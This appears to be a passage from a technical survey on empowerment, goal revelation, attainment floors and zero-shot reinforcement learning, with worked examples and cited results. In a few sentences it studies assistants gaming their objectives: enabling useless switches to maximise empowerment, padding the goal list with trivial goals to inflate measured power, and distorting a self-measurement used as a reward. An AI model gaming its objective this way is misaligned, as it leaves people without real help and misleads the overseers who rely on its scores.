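**Goal revelation is at most directed information**, because the goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The difference is $I(A\to\xi\mid G,s)$, the influence that the goal does not explain, such as when a person going to the kitchen chooses at random between two routes. The difference is zero if the goal and the history fully determine the person's actions.

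Ordinary mutual information would not support this step, because people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random, and a person raises a hand if it shows their favourite colour. An observer who sees only the lamp learns nothing about the favourite colour, but one who also sees the hand can work it out. The action is therefore not a relay that carries the goal to the lamp. The step does hold for directed information, as James Massey had already proved for communication channels with feedback.

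**The floor is at most goal revelation.** Assume that no path fulfils two goals, and let the observer guess whichever goal the path fulfils. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Since $C_g^{\zeta}$ is never greater than $C_g$, the average chance of success is at least $2^{I_h(s)}/N$, and the observer's error rate is at most

$$P=1-\frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N}.$$

*Fano's inequality* turns an error rate into a limit on uncertainty. After making a guess, the observer may be unsure whether it is right, which accounts for at most $h(P)=-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$ bits. If it is wrong, the goal is one of the $N-1$ others, which adds at most $P\log_2(N-1)$. The observer started with $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty and must have learned the rest:

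$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h(P)-P\log_2(N-1).$$

If $P$ exceeds $(N-1)/N$, the error rate of a blind guess, the floor is zero.

Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which leads to the intended room with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the other room. If $\zeta=1$, goal revelation, directed information, empowerment and the floor all equal 0.53 bits. If a failed attempt instead leaves the person in the hall, the observer is never misled, so the first three rise to 0.9 bits. The floor stays at 0.53 bits because the person succeeds no more often than before.

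### Influence without attainment

The chain does not work in the other direction. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person can take three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. The environment also has a board with seven switches. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but doing so disables the other.

| What the assistant enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment of each goal |
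|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, at each of the three steps the person can flip any one of the seven or wait, which makes $8^3=512$ paths. With the doors, they can enter one of four rooms at one of three times or stay outside throughout, which makes 13 paths. An assistant that maximises empowerment would enable the switches and leave the person unable to attain anything. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

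Maximising goal revelation instead would not solve the problem. Suppose one button should open the kitchen and another the library, but their effects are swapped. A person who wants one room always ends up in the other. Their behaviour still identifies the goal perfectly, so goal revelation is 1 bit, as it would be with correct wiring, but attainment is zero for both goals. A measure that stays the same when the goals are swapped cannot distinguish the faulty wiring from the correct wiring.

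An agent that invents its own skills doesn't have this problem, because its labels have no meaning before training, whereas a person who wants to go to the kitchen already has a goal. A person who noticed the swap could press the other button, and their empowerment of 1 bit correctly measures what they could then do. The zero attainment applies to a person who does not adapt. Which number is relevant depends on whether people will learn how the device works, which is harder when it has more buttons.

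#### Random worlds

To see how the quantities behave in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person could take eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the best action for their goal.

The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.69 remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.14 remained because the same action was sometimes best for two goals, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

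The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor in 41.8%. Chance would produce agreement in 2%, so the measures are clearly related. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But these environments contained no useless switches or swapped buttons, so agreement could be much lower in the real world.

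#### Watching a system in use

Attainment is hard to observe directly, since it concerns goals that a person might have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor from two averages in a system's logs. One is $\bar P$, how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing. The other is $\bar K$, how many of the $N$ goals a path fulfils, whether anyone intended them or not. Then

$$I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\ge\;\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

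The floor compares how often people achieve a goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by accident. If there are ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time and a path fulfils two goals on average, the floor is 1.2 bits. The goals need not be mutually exclusive, but someone has to record what each person was trying to do. The floor can be positive when people fail more often than chance would predict, so an overseer has to look at $\bar P$ as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring but not for training, because a system rewarded for a measurement of itself has a reason to distort that measurement.

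### Who writes the list of goals

Measuring attainment avoids counting the useless switches only if the list of goals leaves them out. Suppose a person has to choose between the control panel with its eight display settings and the hall with its two rooms. If the list contains only the rooms, the hall is better. If it also contains each display setting, individual power is 3 bits at the panel and 1 bit in the hall, ignoring discounting, so the panel ranks higher, as it does under capacity. The formula weights every listed goal equally, so whoever writes the list decides which kinds of influence count.

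An assistant that can affect the list of goals can easily raise its score by adding more, because each attainable goal increases the sum and unattainable ones don't reduce it. A thousand trivial goals that the person can attain at once are worth almost 10 bits, although the person has gained nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant maximising individual power can game its choice of goals in this way, and they do not claim that any of their three quantities is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham likewise fear "convenient" goal sets and world models that make people look more powerful than they are.

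Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general, so that at least the individual assistant wouldn't write it. They also suggest a compromise with goal inference. The assistant would start with equal weights, then replace them with probabilities that it updates as it watches the person. The faster it updated them, the more it would act like an assistant that infers goals rather than one that protects every option on the list.

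## Objectives that include a model of future goals

Designers build in assumptions about later goals when they choose which objects an agent learns to control, which goals it practises, or which rewards it trains on, even if they don't list the later goals.

### Rewarding control over a chosen object

*Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* introduced MISC, a method in which the designer splits the state into two parts. The *controllable state* $S^c$ is what the agent moves directly, such as the gripper of a robot arm. The *goal state* $S^g$ is what later goals will concern, such as the position of a cube on a table. The agent's reward is an estimate of

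$$I(S^g;S^c)=H(S^g)-H(S^g\mid S^c).$$

This is high when the cube visits many positions and one can tell from the gripper where the cube is. A neural network $T$ estimates it from below by comparing real pairs of gripper and cube positions with shuffled ones:

$$I(S^g;S^c)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

All the pairs come from one episode, so an agent that never moves the cube gets no reward. In a recorded example, the reward peaked as the gripper picked up the cube and stayed near zero while it held the cube still.

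The paper proves that $I(S^c;S^g)=I(A;S^g)$ if the controllable state is a smooth, uniquely invertible function of the action $A$, and presents this as an equivalence with empowerment. In the robot tasks, this condition can hold for one step from a known position, but not for positions pooled over an episode, because an action is a change in the gripper's position and leads to different positions from different starting points. The right-hand side is also the mutual information under the agent's current behaviour, so it is effective empowerment rather than capacity. High mutual information also doesn't always mean that the agent has influence. A gripper that followed a randomly rolling ball would score highly without affecting the ball, like the robot that copied a lamp.

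With no other reward, simulated arms learned to push a cube, slide a puck and pick up a cube. The table lists the best success rates for agents that also received a reward for the task. DISCERN, an earlier method, rewards mutual information between the state an agent reaches and the goal it was given.

| Training reward | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 12% | 4% |
| Task and DISCERN | 21% | 4% |
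| Task, DISCERN and MISC | 95% | 49% |
| Task and MISC | 95% | 50% |

MISC accounts for nearly all of the improvement. These agents knew their task during training, but in another experiment, agents trained on MISC alone and received the task reward afterwards. They learned the tasks, whereas agents that had started with DIAYN did not. This is limited evidence about later goals, because the designers had already singled out the object whose position defined every test goal in the arm tasks.

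In the revised version, *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (2021), Zhao, Gao and colleagues rename the two parts the agent and its surroundings. They argue that a robot's designer can easily tell these apart, but acknowledge that new methods are needed where the division is unclear or works poorly.

### Practising goals in advance

MISC specifies which object matters but not where anyone will want it. In *goal-conditioned* training, the agent practises particular goals. It draws a goal $g$ with probability $p(g)$, tries to reach it with a policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ that receives the goal as an input, and learns from the result. It therefore improves

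$$\sum_g p(g)\,C_g(\pi),$$

where $C_g(\pi)$ is its attainment of goal $g$. This is average attainment, with the sampling probabilities in the place of the goal distribution.

The probability of sampling each goal matters because practice is limited. With unlimited practice and a network that could represent every policy, the agent would master every reachable goal it samples, however rarely. Suppose a robot has 400 attempts to divide between reaching the kitchen and reaching the library. Its chance of failing at each goal starts at 1 and halves with every 100 attempts at that goal, and practice at one doesn't help with the other.

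| Attempts, kitchen and library | Success if 90% of requests are for the kitchen | Success if 90% are for the library |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 360 and 40 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

Sampling a robot's practice goals from the states it has visited assumes that later requests will resemble its past. If the robot has spent 90% of its time in the kitchen, about 90% of its practice goals will be there, as in the last row. Rules such as Skew-Fit favour rarely visited states, which moves practice towards the equal split in the first row. Which rule is better depends on the later requests, and neither uses any information about them. An equal split also depends on how states are defined. If the kitchen has a dial with eight positions and each counts as a separate state, the library gets only a ninth of the attempts when all nine states are practised equally.

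The size of a goal's reward matters as well as its frequency. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) models random goals by drawing a goal state from the recorded states and setting the reward for reaching it to $1/\rho(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is that state's share of the recordings. If the kitchen makes up 90% of the recordings and the library 10%, the kitchen is the goal 90% of the time with a reward of 1.11, and the library is the goal 10% of the time with a reward of 10. Probability times reward is 1 for both, so the two rooms count equally even though the goals are drawn from visited states. As in Kreps's theorem, only the product of a goal's probability and its value matters.

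### Agents that choose what to practise

The agent in *Control What You Can* chooses which kind of task to attempt. It prefers tasks on which its success rate is changing, and it receives an extra reward for surprising events, such as a tool moving when the agent bumps into it. It also learns which tasks to carry out before others.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated arena with a tool, a heavy object that moves only with the tool, an object that responds to only half of the attempts to move it, and an object that moves at random. The agent first learned to move itself, then practised with the tool and the unreliable object, and turned to the heavy object after about 3.5 million steps. Four comparison methods that gave every task equal time learned only to move themselves. Part of that gap comes from the agent's planning and its use of surprise, because an otherwise identical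 agent that picked tasks uniformly still learned the hard tasks, but more slowly.

Once progress levelled off, the agent focused mostly on the unreliable object, because its success rate with that object kept fluctuating by chance. An agent that follows learning progress practises tasks on which its performance seems to be changing, and these may not be the tasks it is later asked to do.

Where goals come from affects how well empowerment works. This agent forms goals from what it can learn to control. If it also chose its later goals this way, its control would predict those goals, and a measure of control would capture roughly what matters for them. Children inspired this work, because they play with whatever is within reach and so learn to manipulate it. But people also have goals that don't come from what they can control. A hungry person wants a meal whether or not they have learned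 to cook, and a robot's owner does not choose errands by what the robot finds easy to learn. Even this agent didn't form its goals entirely on its own, since the designers specified which groups of variables could be goals and the environment drew the target values at random.

### From a reward to a policy

Many later goals involve more than reaching a single state. For example, a reward may favour one room twice as much as another, or penalise a third. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, an agent trains on recordings without rewards. Once given a reward function, the agent must produce a policy without further learning or planning.

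*Successor features* make this possible by describing each state with a short list of numbers $\phi(s)$ and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s)=\phi(s)^{\top}z,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

The vector $\psi^{\pi}$ contains the discounted total of each feature the agent will collect, so the value of an action is $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}z$. In the three-room building, let the features be $(1,0)$ in the kitchen, $(0,1)$ in the library and $(0,0)$ in the hall. With $\gamma=0.9$, the robot collects $(9,0)$ if it goes left and $(0,9)$ if it goes right. If the kitchen is later worth 2 and the library 1, then $z=(2,1)$. Going left is then worth 18 and going right 9, so the robot goes left. If every state has its own feature, $\psi$ is the discounted time spent in each state, as *Predictive representations*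 (2024) notes.

The agent usually finds $z$ by least squares from a sample of states labelled with their rewards. In theory, it then has an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of its features, but not for other rewards. Suppose the robot has a single feature, which is 1 in the kitchen and the library and 0 in the hall. When someone requests the kitchen, least squares on one sample from each room gives $z=0.5$. Both doors then score 4.5, so the robot can only guess which one leads to the kitchen.

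*Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, learn the features instead. They approximate $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$, the discounted number of visits to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, by a product of two learned lists of numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding up over $s'$ gives the value of the action:

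$$\sum_{s'}M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}z,\qquad z=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big].$$

Once the agent has a reward, it computes $z$ by averaging $B$ over the recorded states, weighting each by its reward, and takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this method did better than successor features in a wider range of settings in a 2023 comparison by Touati and colleagues.

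Training still involves an assumption about rewards, because the network has to learn policies for many values of $z$ and someone has to decide how to sample those values. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free".

### Which rewards the features serve

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. The three-room building therefore needs at least 9 dimensions, and a continuous world needs infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the errors in predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, if the reward-weighted average of $B$ is zero, the agent predicts a value of zero for every action, so multiplying the reward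 by a thousand multiplies the error by a thousand.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the original method can fail to converge, because the policy depends on $F$ and $F$ depends on the policy. Their alternative learns to predict only the recorded behaviour, then chooses the best action assuming that behaviour will follow. This is only one step of policy improvement and may fall short of the best policy, but zero-shot performance was 24% better on average across ten control domains. Such an average doesn't show which rewards a method performs poorly on.

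With few features, the training distribution determines which rewards the agent can optimise. Ollivier analyses an agent that can go anywhere and has just one feature. If rewards are normally distributed, the best feature is zero in all but two states, so the agent in effect compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the better one. If each task is to reach a single state, the best feature gives each state a different number, so that $z$ identifies the goal.

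Suppose a building has ten rooms and travel time doesn't matter. The table compares the two-room feature with one that numbers the rooms at equal intervals from −9 to 9. In each column, the robot has trained its policies for that kind of task.

| Feature | Average reward, independent standard normal rewards | Success when one random room is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero in two rooms, with opposite signs | 0.56 | 30% |
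| Different in every room | 0.40 | 100% |

Neither feature is better in general. A robot trained for normal rewards would fail at most single-room errands, even though both task distributions are symmetric across all ten rooms.

In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, the same features are best for both kinds of task, but that result holds approximately for agents that stay close to a reference policy. The robot here goes straight to the best room it can identify, so the two results need not conflict. How much the choice of distribution matters depends partly on how far the agent will adapt.

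VISR, a skill-discovery method, trains skills to maximise the mutual information between their labels and the features of the states they visit. Although VISR was not designed with a distribution of later rewards in mind, Ollivier shows that, apart from a difference in scaling, its algorithm maximises average performance on rewards that are independent and normally distributed across states. An information-theoretic objective can therefore contain an implicit distribution of goals.

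Other assumptions enter through the recordings and the way the agent receives its reward:

- Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that earlier methods did poorly when the recordings covered few states. Their simpler method, which predicts future states and keeps the features distinct from one another, still worked.
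- A least-squares fit can reproduce high rewards inaccurately, as *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out, and these are the rewards the agent most needs to find.
- Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, note that current methods expect someone to supply states labelled with rewards. They propose using the trained model to explore when nobody can.
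- In a grid world, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such models adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment but failed in new environments. Agents trained on many tasks generalised better as training became more diverse, but they needed many reward functions.

### Choosing variables is choosing goals

As with the choice of sensors, a designer who measures empowerment over only some variables makes an assumption about goals. Let $w=f(s)$ be the variables that count. If every later reward depends on $w$ alone, so that $r(s)=g(f(s))$, then

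$$\sum_s\rho^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)=\sum_w\rho^{\pi}(w)\,g(w).$$

Two policies that spend the same share of time at each value of $w$ then earn the same reward, even if they differ in other ways, so ignoring the other variables does no harm. But if a later reward depends on one of those variables, the measure does not count the agent's ability to control it. In effect, the designer has given such rewards a probability of zero. SEE's designers counted only the ball's position, so they assumed that goals would concern the ball.

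Experiments with MISC used the same formula each time and show how much the results depend on the choice of variables. Rewarding dependence between the gripper's position and the cube's rotation raised the estimated mutual information between them from 0.017 to 0.461 during training. When the reward used the velocities of the gripper and the cube instead, the agent learned nothing. A wheeled robot rewarded for dependence between its left and right wheels learned to balance and drive in a straight line.

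*Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to select the variables automatically. It measures how strongly each variable depends on random actions, treats those with a strong dependence as controllable, and considers the rest as possible goals. The estimated dependence was 0.202 for the gripper's position and 0.000 for the cube's. This method picks out things that the agent doesn't yet control, but it can't distinguish a cube that the agent hasn't touched from a lamp that the agent can never affect. It also doesn't account for which variables anyone cares about.

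Counting every variable doesn't avoid the problem, because the position of a dial then counts as much as the position of the robot. A designer can leave out variables that matter only as means. In the arena with the heavy object, someone who cares only about that object doesn't need to list the tool as a goal, since a capable agent would use the tool anyway. But early in training, the agent can't influence the heavy object, so it gets no signal to learn from. Two of the comparison methods failed to move the object even when the researchers added hand-designed rewards. Practising with the tool can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody will ever set a goal for the tool itself, and the best distribution of practice goals may differ from the distribution of goals requested later.

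### Broad assumptions and specific ones

A defender of empowerment can concede that it makes an implicit assumption about goals but argue that a broad, weak assumption is safer than a specific one that may be wrong. This is true with two rooms, where dividing practice equally succeeds on 75% of requests whichever room is popular, while favoring the wrong room lowers success to 31%.

When there are many possible goals, preparing equally for all of them leaves little practice for each. Suppose the building has twenty rooms and the robot still has 400 attempts. If it spreads them equally, it succeeds on 13% of requests, whichever rooms are requested. If its designer expects 90% of requests to be for the kitchen and divides the practice accordingly, it succeeds on 92% of kitchen requests and 1% of the others. This is better overall whenever the kitchen accounts for more than about 13% of requests,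 so the robot would still do better than with equal practice if the true share were only 20%. Equal practice is safer only in that it protects against the worst case, in which nobody requests the kitchen. Its disadvantage would be smaller if practice in reaching one room helped with the others.

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, found a similar cost in zero-shot learning. Designers usually draw training rewards by choosing $z$ uniformly from all directions in a space of $d$ features. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances of what different policies achieve along the main directions of this space, the variance of their returns, averaged over such rewards, is

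$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i.$$

If policies differ in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average variance across features is 1 with two features and 0.04 with fifty. With fifty, good and bad policies score similarly on most training rewards, and noise can hide the difference. The average would not fall if each added feature varied as much as the original two, so the problem comes from broadening the rewards to include directions that the agent's behaviour cannot affect.

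Their remedy is to take short stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each and use the result, scaled to length 1, as $z$. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods. Bendib and colleagues point out that common test tasks, such as walking or jumping, resemble behaviour that is likely to appear in recordings, so the method's assumption about future goals was roughly right for these tests. It could be wrong elsewhere. For example, if each feature is 1 in a given room and 0 outside it, a reward taken from recordings never has a negative weight, so the robot would never practise staying out of the kitchen.

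One compromise, which Ollivier recommends, is to train on a mixture of different kinds of reward. This is simple because average performance on a mixture is the weighted average of performance on its parts. The agent can alternate between them during training. In the two-room example, 300 attempts at the kitchen and 100 at the library give 84% success if the kitchen is the popular room, one percentage point less than with the more extreme bet. If the library is the popular room, success is 54% instead of 31%.
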